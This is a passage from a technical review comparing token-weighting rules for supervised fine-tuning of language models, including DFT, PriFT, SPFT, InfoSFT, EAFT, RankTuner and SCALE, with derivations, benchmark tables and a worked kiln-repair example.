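Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where moving and fixed weights lead. Let P be the demonstrators' distribution and Q₀ the model's starting distribution. Suppose training proceeds in rounds, with the weights held at the model's current probabilities, Qₖ, during each round. The average loss in a round is

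−Σ P Qₖ log Q

This is the SFT loss with P replaced by P × Qₖ, so it is lowest when the new distribution is proportional to P × Qₖ. If every round reaches its optimum, then after *k* rounds

Qₖ ∝ Q₀ × P^k

When the weights R come from a frozen model, the optimum is proportional to P × R and does not change during training. The table applies both rules to the earlier example, using a base model that gives the three continuations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

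| Training | Commonest | Second | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fixed weights | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Moving weights, 2 rounds | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Moving weights, 5 rounds | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

With moving weights, the model ends up putting all its probability on the most common continuation, which is also where the DFT loss is lowest. Real training takes small steps, and the weights change before a round finishes, so the calculation shows the direction of the drift but not its speed.

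For the targets to differ, the data must also contain different continuations of the same context. If a context has only one continuation, SFT, fixed weights and moving weights all train the model toward giving that continuation a probability of 1. The weights then affect only how fast the model learns each token and which tokens prevail when their updates conflict.

### A frozen copy

PriFT computes its token weights with a copy of the model frozen before fine-tuning. Its simpler version, PriFT-prob, uses DFT's weight but never updates it. A second version, PriFT-mass, adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one, and ignores the demonstrated token if the total is below 0.5. A token with probability 0.1 therefore counts fully if nine others are equally likely, but is ignored if a single other token has probability 0.9.

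PriFT-prob and DFT differ only in whether the weights change during training, so comparing them isolates the effect of freezing the weights. *PriFT* trained seven models on 100,000 mathematics solutions. Pass@16 allows 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Average accuracy: DFT / PriFT-prob | Pass@16: before / DFT / PriFT-prob |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.9 / 39.7 | 64.1 / 53.9 / 68.6 |
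| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.4 / 36.7 | 66.4 / 57.4 / 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 / 32.8 | 58.0 / 54.3 / 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.4 / 31.4 | 57.3 / 54.2 / 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 / 15.9 | 19.3 / 44.3 / 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.0 / 21.7 | 49.6 / 43.8 / 52.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.6 / 19.6 | 47.5 / 45.3 / 49.3 |

Freezing the weights raised pass@16 on all seven models but clearly raised average accuracy on only two. This fits the calculation, because a fixed target mainly helps the model keep more of its alternative solutions. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PriFT-prob's lead in average accuracy persisted over three runs (39.2 against 36.3) and when the researchers rescaled both methods' weights to the same average.

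Computing the token probabilities with the frozen model takes one extra forward pass over the data. A training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the compute for one epoch of training, or a sixth for two. The developer can store one probability per token, so the frozen model doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

However, freezing the weights does not help an isolated unlikely token. In the two-token model of learning, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 needs about 560 units of training time to reach 0.5 with PriFT-prob, compared with 108 with DFT and 5.6 with SFT. PriFT-prob is slower than DFT because it keeps the token's weight at 0.01, while DFT raises the weight as the model learns the token. PriFT-mass would usually drop such a token. *PriFT* acknowledges that important tokens in specialised subjects may start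 with low probabilities.

In one of its own experiments, for example, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on the 10,000 medical questions using either the more likely half of the tokens or the less likely half.

| Tokens used | Probabilities from the model being trained | Probabilities from the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| More likely half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Less likely half | 33.8 | 35.7 |

SFT on all tokens scored 33.4, and PriFT-prob, which favours likely tokens, scored 35.8. The frozen copy was the better reference for both halves, but that doesn't mean likely tokens should get more weight. Training on the less likely half beat training on the more likely half by about five points and almost matched PriFT-prob.

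According to *PriFT*, freezing the reference model isn't enough. The researchers trained the model with DFT on different amounts of medical data, then froze each version to use as a reference. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples gave substantially worse results than the untouched model, and with enough training, the reference did worse than moving weights. The paper concludes that the reference must be free of fine-tuning. But every new model in this test started from the untouched checkpoint, so the results would also fit a simpler rule, that the reference should match the model at the start of its training.

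Those two rules conflict when a developer fine-tunes a chat model, because an earlier checkpoint, from before instruction training, is also available. *PriFT* uses "pretrained" for whichever model enters fine-tuning, so its experiments don't show which checkpoint is better. The earlier checkpoint's obvious weakness is that it lacks whatever the chat model learned later. For example, if the chat model already refuses dangerous requests, its frozen copy would give a demonstrated refusal a high weight, while the earlier checkpoint would discount it.

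### Anchors and ratios

Anchored SFT keeps DFT's moving weights and adds a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from a fixed base model to the current one (λ = 0.05). *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the combination with each of its parts. The scores are LLaMA-2-7B's averages on three medical tests, on which it averaged 31.4 before training.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
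|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

With 10,000 examples, neither the discount nor the penalty helped alone, but together they raised the score by more than ten points. The model probably did not learn much medicine, because ten times as much data brought no further gain. Random guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25, so the model may mainly have become better at choosing an answer from what it already knew. In Heimann and Jacob's tests, Anchored SFT also failed to teach the legal facts.

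The penalty compares whole next-token distributions, so the base model normally has to stay in memory during training. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes Anchored SFT on a 744-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.2, with a frozen copy loaded alongside it. Instead of the full KL divergence, it uses an estimate based only on the demonstrated token. If *r* is the frozen model's probability for that token divided by the current model's, the penalty is

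0.1 × (*r* − 1 − log *r*)

This estimate could trap unlikely tokens. Differentiating the loss with respect to log *p* gives a net push of

*p* − 0.1 × (1 − *r*)

The first term is DFT's push, which is tiny when *p* is small. The second is the pull back towards the base model, which grows quickly as the token becomes likelier. For a token that starts at 0.02, the two balance at about 0.028, and the net push is then negative until *p* reaches 0.072. By this calculation, any token that starts below 0.025 gets stuck unless updates for other tokens carry it past the range where the net push is negative. The full KL penalty doesn't cause this problem, because its pull on an unlikely token's logit is also small. With λ = 0.05, the token's probability in the two-token model still reaches about 0.95.

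A fixed anchor also holds the model at a permanent compromise between the data and the base model. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) compares this with a moving anchor. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under the base model and would reach 0.9 with SFT. If the pulls towards both are equal and there is only one rival token, a fixed anchor leaves the token at 0.30. If the anchor instead moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the SFT model in each round, and the model keeps up, the token reaches 0.59 after ten rounds and eventually 0.9. DFT sharpens its predictions because each round multiplies the model's own preferences back into its target, so movement alone doesn't explain the sharpening.

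Importance-weighted SFT uses two models. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, observe that SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and add weights that tighten the bound. As given in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8.

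If the reference is a copy of the starting model, every token begins with a weight of 1, however unlikely it is. "Exhaust" would get the full SFT update at first, and more if its probability rose. So would "180", because the ratio measures only how much a token's probability has changed, not whether the token is right. Feedback also remains, though the limits cap one token's weight at nine times another's. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7 percent on AIME 2024, while *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports 17.64 percent for the same method in its own comparison, so these scores depend heavily on the rest of the set-up.

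### A frozen copy that has the answer

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT) gives the frozen copy information that the model being trained doesn't receive, such as the correct final answer to a mathematics problem. The frozen copy is given the problem, the answer and the demonstration so far, and the probability it assigns to the next demonstrated token becomes that token's weight.

By Bayes' rule, the weight equals

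the frozen copy's ordinary probability for the token × (chance of the answer after the token ÷ chance of the answer before it)

A token gains weight if it makes the correct answer more likely. Suppose the frozen copy gives "But" in the kiln response a probability of 0.02, and the chance of reaching the right waiting time rises from 0.2 before "But" to 0.7 after it. The weight is multiplied by the ratio of those chances, 3.5, so it rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

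The same formula limits how much the answer can raise a token's weight. Since the chance of reaching the answer after the token cannot exceed 1, the ratio here cannot exceed 5, and the weight on "But" cannot exceed 0.1. An unlikely turning point gets a high weight only if the model had very little chance of reaching the answer without it. The formula also assumes that the model's predictions with and without the answer belong to one consistent probability distribution, which is only approximately true of real language models. Hu and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and read off the token's probability, without computing the ratio.

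Four models were trained on about 10,000 mathematics solutions. Each cell gives the average accuracy over five tests, followed by pass@8. PriFT is the frozen copy without the answer.

| Model | SFT | DFT | PriFT | SPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26.0 / 50.6 | 29.6 / 46.4 | 27.8 / 54.8 | 32.9 / 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.9 / 57.5 | 35.9 / 49.8 | 38.7 / 59.8 | 42.7 / 64.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.9 / 48.6 | 25.0 / 44.0 | 25.8 / 48.6 | 25.9 / 49.1 |
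| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.4 / 56.3 | 42.1 / 58.5 | 48.6 / 66.0 | 47.8 / 64.9 |

Adding the answer raised average accuracy by four or five points on the two Qwen2.5-Math models but made almost no difference on the Qwen3 models. When Hu and colleagues let the reference with the answer change along with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B instead of keeping it frozen, average accuracy fell from 32.9 to 29.8, although pass@8 fell by less than a point.

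A second version of the method, SPFT-SR, achieved even higher average accuracy on three of the four models. It gives zero weight to every token whose probability, with the answer in the prompt, is below the average for its response. If that average were 0.8, it would ignore even a token with a probability of 0.7, so this version discards far more than the rare tokens.

Giving the judging model more information does not always help. On Python problems, a short outline of the algorithm and data structures worked best, with an average score of 59.7 on four tests. Putting the full reference program in the prompt gave an average of 57.7, slightly below the 58.0 for PriFT, which adds no extra information. A model that can see the whole program assigns high probability to nearly all of its tokens, including routine ones, so the weights no longer pick out the important choices.

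SPFT's main limitation is that each demonstration needs a checkable answer or an outline of this kind. Hu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and code, and they list noisy and subjective outcomes as open problems. The final answer also helps little with facts that don't affect it.

### A second opinion

Rho-1, which appeared in 2024 as a method for continued pretraining, selects tokens by the loss gap described earlier, using a reference trained on trusted data. The gap equals

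log(reference probability ÷ current probability)

In the kiln example, the model trained on the manual gives "exhaust" a gap of 3.8 over the base model, and "180" a gap of zero. The comparison would keep the fact and drop the error. But the developer needs trusted data that covers the fact, and must train a second model on it.

A stronger general model avoids that extra training. *PriFT* tested this with its simple weights, and taking them from a mathematics model of the same size raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy from 15.9 to 17.0. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a reference model nearly five times as large lowered average accuracy from 31.4 to 30.4 and pass@16 from 63.7 to 59.9. A stronger model may assign high probability to solution steps that a smaller one can't yet use. It also takes more compute to run, and the comparison is simple only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

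Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, show a weakness in judging tokens by the gap alone. They study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is the same gap that Rho-1 uses. Consider two tokens:

| | Student | Teacher | Gap | Difference in probability |
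|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the teacher | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.30 | 0.72 |
| Unlikely under both | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 0.0009 |

The gaps are identical, but the teacher gives only the first token a high probability. Zhao and colleagues call tokens with a probability of at most 1 percent under both models "low-low" tokens. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on only the 10 percent of tokens with the largest gaps, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, low-low tokens made up a fifth of the selection but half of its total score. Replacing them with the next-best tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 25.6 to 38.4 percent. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, so the low-low tokens seem to have hindered learning. But training on a random 80 percent of all tokens also reached 38.4 percent, which suggests that the tokens with the largest gaps were a poor selection to begin with.

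DIAL-OPD ranks tokens by a mixture of the two measures:

|gap|^(1−β) × |difference in probability|^β

At β = 0.5, the first token scores 1.29 and the second 0.05. The method trains only on the highest-scoring tokens. With 40 percent of the tokens, it beat training on all of them by up to 5.25 points on average.

This evidence comes from tokens that the student sampled, and it may not carry over to demonstrations. A token that the student samples with a probability of 0.0001 is usually a random error, whereas a demonstrator may have written such a token deliberately. Even the stronger model in the kiln example gives "exhaust" a probability of only 0.03, because it hasn't seen the manual. A high probability from the teacher is therefore a good reason to keep a token that the student rates as unlikely, but a low one is a weaker reason to drop it, especially when the demonstrations contain facts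 that no available model has learned.

### Errors that the reference shares

Any reference derived from the base model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the base model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer 0.05, and nine in ten demonstrators answer correctly. SFT would train the model to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9. If each answer is instead weighted by its probability under the frozen base model, the correct answer gets 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the misconception gets 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the target probability for the correct answer is only 0.32. The model would still prefer the misconception however long it trained. Weights that are updated as the model trains do better here, since the correct answer reaches 0.81 after two rounds and keeps rising.

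A larger teacher trained on much the same text as the student may have learned the same misconception, so it offers less protection than its size suggests. It would then assign high probability to the mistaken demonstrations, and the correct ones would be unlikely under both models.

Giving the reference model the answer helps only if the answer is right. Hu and colleagues took their answers from verified solutions. If a developer instead copied the kiln's waiting time from the demonstration without checking it, the frozen copy's prompt would contain the wrong answer, 180 minutes. The frozen copy would then give "180" a probability close to 1, making the error one of the most heavily weighted tokens in the response.

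## Can a better weighting rule separate noise from signal?

Using a different reference model changes which tokens look unlikely. Several research groups have instead kept the model being trained as the reference and changed the rule that turns its predictions into weights. Some of their rules still depend only on *p*, while others also use predictive entropy. One method leaves SFT unchanged and adjusts the result afterwards.

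### A weight that peaks in the middle

*InfoSFT* starts from a limit on how far training may move the model, measured by KL divergence, and works out which weights make the best use of it. Let *p* be the model's probability for the demonstrated token and P the demonstrators' probability for it, meaning how often they would write it in that context. Rewarding the token, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplies its odds by e^u, where *u* is the reward divided by the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's then changes by

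log(1 − *p* + *p*e^u) − P*u*

The derivative with respect to *u* is the token's new probability minus P. The best update therefore raises the token to the demonstrators' own probability and no further, which requires

*u* = logit(P) − logit(*p*), where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*))

In the policy-gradient view of SFT, a token's weight is *p* times its reward, so the ideal weight is

*p* × (logit(P) − logit(*p*))

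If P is 0.6 and *p* is 0.1, the weight is 0.26. If P is 0.1 and *p* is 0.6, the weight is −1.56, and training makes the demonstrated token less likely because the model already overuses it.

This ideal rule could separate some noise from signal. Few demonstrators would make the same typing error, so its P is low, while most people who know the kiln would give the same fault code. But a developer with one demonstration per prompt doesn't know P. *InfoSFT* replaces it with a constant, 0.93, and sets negative weights to zero:

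weight = *p* × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(*p*))

The constant comes from the model's average confidence in its own correct answers, which ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 across models and datasets. Only P contained information from outside the model, so the practical weight depends on *p* alone, as it does in DFT.

Only the ratios between a rule's weights matter, so the last two columns divide each weight by its value at *p* = 0.5.

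| Token probability *p* | DFT weight | InfoSFT weight | DFT, relative | InfoSFT, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

InfoSFT's weight peaks near *p* = 0.57 and is zero above 0.93. It discounts unlikely tokens relative to moderately likely ones, though less than DFT does, and it also discounts tokens the model already predicts well. In the earlier example of 95 tokens at 0.99 and five at 0.01, the five unlikely tokens account for all of the push under InfoSFT, compared with 5 percent under DFT. But the weight approaches zero as *p* does, which is why InfoSFT on its own could not teach a model the marker that opens a reasoning trace.

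*InfoSFT* also proves that its rule brings the model closer to the demonstrators than DFT or SFT does for the same amount of change to the model. The proof assumes that the model gives every demonstrated token a probability below about 0.126. In worked mathematics solutions, where the mean token probability is around 0.8, most tokens are above that limit, so the proof doesn't explain the results there.

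Those results are still good. The table compares InfoSFT with the higher-scoring of SFT and DFT in the same mathematics experiment. The models again generated single answers without sampling.

| Model and test | Single answer: best of SFT and DFT / InfoSFT | Pass@8: best of SFT and DFT / InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 61.6 / 66.2 | 81.1 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 31.3 / 41.0 | 56.4 / 67.5 |
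| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 65.4 / 69.7 | 84.4 / 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.9 / 43.4 | 62.1 / 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 24.0 / 27.8 | 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 8.4 / 13.2 | 31.7 / 35.2 |

InfoSFT's lead in single answers matters most, because less noisy sampling cannot explain it, though it might explain DFT's lead. On code, InfoSFT did about as well as DFT, with slightly lower scores on MultiPL-E for all three models.

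*InfoSFT* also compares how well models keep their other abilities at a given score on the new task, which most studies of forgetting don't do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,700 chemistry questions at five learning rates, for one or two passes, which gave ten models per loss. They plotted each model's chemistry score against its average on coding, instruction-following and mathematics. InfoSFT had the best trade-off between the two, and also produced the model with the highest chemistry score. On 4,000 tool-use examples, SFT reached higher scores than InfoSFT but lost more of the model's other abilities. So for this one model, InfoSFT's better retention doesn't come just from learning less.

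### Thresholds and moving exponents

In GFT, Gan and colleagues apply DFT's weight, *p*, only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold, and give the rest the full weight of 1. Accuracy peaked with the threshold near 0.7. At that setting, the rule differs from DFT only on tokens with a probability above 0.7, where the push is at most 0.3, so the kiln's fault code gets the same small weight as it does under DFT.

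In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT's threshold without its comparison of several responses performed about as well as DFT. The model scored 63.91 on MATH with the threshold alone, compared with 64.35 for DFT and 60.66 for SFT. It scored 65.97 with the comparison alone and 70.50 with the full method, so both parts help.

In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues propose Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), which adjusts the discount at each position according to how concentrated the model's next-token distribution is. DEFT stays close to SFT when the distribution is spread out and discounts unlikely tokens more as it becomes more concentrated.

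### Protecting what the model is sure of

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) relies on entropy more directly. Diao and colleagues designed it to reduce the weight of confident conflicts, which they consider the main cause of forgetting. Its weight is

entropy over the 20 most likely tokens ÷ log 20

EAFT's weight runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when 20 tokens are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which token was demonstrated. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.77 when the model finds ten tokens equally likely, but 0.11 when it gives one other token a probability of 0.9. EAFT also gives a low weight to tokens the model confidently gets right, but their gradients are small under any weighting rule.

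Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-following models on 19,000 mathematics problems with verified solutions from a larger model. Each cell shows the average score on three mathematics tests, followed by the average on three general tests. All scores are averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
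| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence for EAFT. With EAFT, it gained 21.7 points in mathematics, almost as much as with SFT, and lost about a third as much general ability. The smallest model had little to learn, since even SFT raised its score by only 1.1 points. There was also little to learn on the tests outside mathematics. On tool use, SFT raised the score from 60.5 to 61.4 and EAFT to 60.8, while general ability fell by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT.

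Diao and colleagues also tried dropping the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy instead of reducing their weight. The smallest model's mathematics score then fell to 65.6, below its score before training. They conclude that confident conflicts contain signals the model needs for the new task, and so concede that the tokens EAFT suppresses are not simply noise.

In-Distribution Fine-Tuning, another method from 2026, similarly favours demonstrated tokens that resemble what the model would write itself.

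### The opposite rule

Yu and colleagues combine the same two quantities, *p* and entropy, but put the most emphasis where EAFT puts the least. Their method, RankTuner, compares the demonstrated token's rank with an expected rank. The rank is the token's position when the model's candidates are ordered from most to least likely, and the expected rank is the average position of a token sampled from the model. When ten tokens are equally likely, the expected rank is 5.5, so a demonstrated token in fifth place is unremarkable. When the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the expected rank is 1.1, so a demonstrated token in second place ranks clearly lower than expected.

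In training, they approximate this comparison with the weight

(*p* × *s*)^(−K)

Here *s* is a lower bound on the expected rank, computed from the entropy or, when the entropy is low, from the most likely token's probability. The exponent K decreases as the larger of two values, *s* and the token's actual rank, increases. For mathematics, the method multiplies the result by *p*.

| Demonstrated token | DFT | EAFT | RankTuner, general tasks | RankTuner, mathematics |
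|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equally likely tokens, fifth in rank, *p* = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Confident conflict, *p* = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| The model's confident favourite, *p* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The reversal is complete only in the general version. In mathematics, where Yu and colleagues ran their main tests, RankTuner still gives a confident conflict about a quarter of the weight of a familiar token. This version discounts less than DFT does and adds weight for confident mistakes.

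They trained two models on 10,000 mathematics solutions. The scores below are averages over five tests. TALR is the discount whose steepness varies with the batch's loss.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: average accuracy / pass@16 | Qwen3-8B: average accuracy / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 / 57.3 | 33.1 / 57.7 |
| SFT | 23.4 / 57.2 | 25.1 / 56.0 |
| EAFT | 24.0 / 55.7 | 26.2 / 59.9 |
| DFT | 34.6 / 53.8 | 38.6 / 56.7 |
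| TALR | 37.5 / 59.9 | 39.2 / 63.4 |
| RankTuner | 37.3 / 63.3 | 40.7 / 66.3 |

RankTuner's average accuracy is close to that of TALR, which ignores entropy. RankTuner leads more clearly in pass@16, by about three points on both models.

EAFT barely improves on SFT in this table, and Li and colleagues found the same in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their average scores were 21.93 with SFT, 22.73 with EAFT and 37.52 with DFT. EAFT and DFT both suppress unlikely tokens where the model is confident, but DFT also suppresses them where the model is undecided. Much of DFT's gain in mathematics therefore probably comes from the undecided positions, where a demonstrator's choice of wording is most arbitrary. Confident conflicts may matter for forgetting, as Diao and colleagues claim, but they don't seem to be what limits SFT's scores on these tests.

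### Why the same two numbers led to opposite rules

Diao and colleagues take low entropy as a sign of knowledge worth protecting, while Yu and colleagues take it as a sign that the position has only one right answer, as in the middle of a formula. Both interpretations are sometimes correct.

The two groups also measure success differently. Diao and colleagues start from models that already follow instructions and measure how much general ability they keep. Yu and colleagues mainly measure how well a model does on the kind of problem it trained on. Suppressing a confident conflict can help retention while hurting learning, so each rule can do well on its own test.

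EAFT and RankTuner also protect against different kinds of noise. When Yu and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into solutions, about 40 percent of the inserted tokens ranked in the top tenth by surprisal, compared with 55 percent by entropy and 26 percent by RankTuner's score. RankTuner's advantage was larger for whole sentences. Insertions made up 9 of its 100 highest-scoring stretches, compared with 77 for either surprisal or entropy. The model was often uncertain inside the irrelevant sentences, so a rule that favours uncertain positions would give them heavy weight. But a wrong digit in a calculation is likely to conflict with a confident prediction, and EAFT suppresses such conflicts while RankTuner emphasises them.

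### Correcting the update after training

Li and colleagues argue that no rule of this kind can push a model away from a demonstrated token. DFT, EAFT and *ProFit*'s mask all multiply a token's loss by zero or a positive number, which scales or removes the push towards that token. If SFT has already taught the model something harmful, reweighting the demonstrated tokens cannot directly reverse it.

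The argument is correct, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only a token's direct effect on its own logits. Updates for other tokens can still lower the token's probability through shared parameters. A developer who knew which tokens were harmful could also give them zero weight from the start, so there would be little to reverse.

Their own method, SCALE, trains with ordinary SFT and LoRA, then freezes both the original model and the learned update. For an input *h* to one part of the network, the output becomes

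W*h* + λΔW*h*

where W contains the original parameters and ΔW is the update. At λ = 1 the output is the same as after SFT, and at λ = 0 the update has no effect. A negative λ reverses the update, and a λ above 1 exaggerates it. A small added component, the gate, computes λ separately for each token and each part of the network. The researchers train the gates on 20,000 examples solely to lower the model's predictive entropy.

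| Model | Mathematics: SFT / DFT / SCALE | Code: SFT / DFT / SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47 / 32.81 / 37.84 | 30.19 / 32.81 / 34.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93 / 37.52 / 43.60 | 43.22 / 42.22 / 47.35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00 / 34.66 / 36.57 | 45.72 / 40.04 / 47.34 |

These scores overstate SCALE's performance because the researchers tried 42 ranges for λ and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. This selection could plausibly explain the 1.9-point lead in mathematics on Qwen3-4B-Base. The lead on the smallest model held over three runs with a single range, but that range also came from the search.

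The gates seem to do more than correct errors learned from the data. When the two Qwen2.5-Math models generated mathematics answers, about 40 percent of the λ values were negative and a similar share were above 1. Restricting λ to between 0 and 1 cut the smaller model's average score from 37.05 to 19.44. But on code, removing the negative values from one version raised its HumanEval score from 49.80 to 52.64. If negative values mainly undid learned errors, they should rarely hurt performance. The gates may largely sharpen predictions, which improves scores when a test samples the model's answers.

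SCALE also depends on a link between entropy and correctness. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between one right and one wrong answer. Lowering entropy moves probability towards whichever answer is already ahead, so SCALE pushes the right answer towards 1 if it starts at 0.6, but towards 0 if it starts at 0.4. They acknowledge that the method's signal is wrong in the second case. Suppose that after SFT the model gives "exhaust" 0.4 and "thermocouple" 0.6. SCALE would then raise the probability of "thermocouple", which is the wrong part, and the model would lose some of what it had learned about the kiln.

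### The cases that look identical

The kiln response shows the difficulty that all these rules share. Suppose the model assigns each demonstrated token below a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest among the tokens in the second column. RankTuner's weights are for its general version. Only the ratios between weights in the same column matter.

| Demonstrated token | What the model favours | Should the model learn it? | EAFT | RankTuner |
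|---|---|---|---|---|
| roughly | "about" 0.49, "around" 0.49 | It doesn't matter | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| exhaust | "thermocouple" 0.98 | Yes | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| Sorry | "To" 0.98 | Yes | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| 180 | "160" 0.98 | No | 0.03 | 4.7 |

EAFT keeps the model from learning the wrong waiting time, but also from learning the fault code and the refusal. With RankTuner, the model learns all three. No formula based only on the model's probabilities can fix this. The distribution has the same shape at "exhaust" and "180", and the demonstrated token occupies the same place in it, so rank, expected rank and entropy are the same at both.

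A rule could use the model's internal activations or gradients, which would differ between the two tokens, but those differences would reflect what the model has learned, not what is true of the kiln. Imagine two kilns with identical names and demonstrations. In one, E7 means that the exhaust fan has stopped. In the other, it means that the thermocouple has failed, but the demonstrator misread the manual. The same model trained on the same text would compute the same activations and gradients in both cases, so any rule based on them would give "exhaust" the same weight.

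Diao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for EAFT. They advise against using it to correct outdated facts, because it treats each correction as a conflict and suppresses it. They also warn that if the base model is confidently wrong, EAFT will preserve the error.

Internal signals can still be informative on average. How informative depends on who is more reliable, the model or the demonstrator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two answers are possible, the model is right 95 percent of the time when it is confident, and its mistakes are independent of the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is right 99 percent of the time, then among their disagreements

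demonstrator right, model wrong: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

demonstrator wrong, model right: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

The demonstrator is right in 84 percent of these conflicts, so suppressing them would mostly discard corrections. If the demonstrator is right only 90 percent of the time overall, the figures are 0.045 and 0.095, and it is right in 32 percent of conflicts. EAFT would then be the better choice. But a developer can't learn the demonstrator's accuracy from the model's probabilities, so somebody has to check a sample of the demonstrations.

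### Evidence from outside the model

Checking the final answer is the easiest test to automate. GFT collects eight responses to each problem, including the demonstration, responses from a stronger model and the model's own attempts. It scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If three of eight responses to the kiln question give the right waiting time, each correct response gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The demonstration's answer, "180", is wrong, so GFT would push the model away from the demonstration.

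However, GFT scores the whole response, so it would also lower the probability of "exhaust" and "Sorry", which are in the same demonstration as the error. It would give a positive score to a response with the right waiting time but a wrong fault code. Gan and colleagues tested GFT only on mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong, and they list tasks with subjective rewards as a limitation.

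Other evidence can identify the particular token:

| Token | What could settle whether to learn it |
|---|---|
| exhaust | The kiln's service manual, or a technician |
| 180 | Recalculating 160 degrees at 1 degree a minute |
| But | Checking whether the next step uses the cooling rate without the fan |
| Sorry | The developer's policy on disabling safety locks |
| roughly | Nothing, since other wordings are equally good |

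"Sorry" differs from the others because it is neither true nor false. Whether the model should refuse depends on what the developer wants, which even perfect knowledge of kilns would not reveal.

Several independent demonstrations for the same prompt would also help, because they would let a developer estimate the P in InfoSFT's ideal rule. If nine of ten demonstrators write "exhaust" and one writes "180", the ideal rule stops raising the model's probability of "180" once it reaches 0.1. Ordinary SFT on the same ten responses has the same target, so the developer would benefit more from the extra demonstrations than from the new weights. Agreement among demonstrators also doesn't protect against an error that most of them share.

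Since checking every token is a lot of work, surprisal and entropy are more useful for deciding which tokens to check first. A developer could list the confident conflicts and have a person or an automatic tool compare them with the manual, the arithmetic and the policy. Once the check finds the wrong waiting time, the developer can change "180" to "160" and train on every token of the corrected response at full weight.
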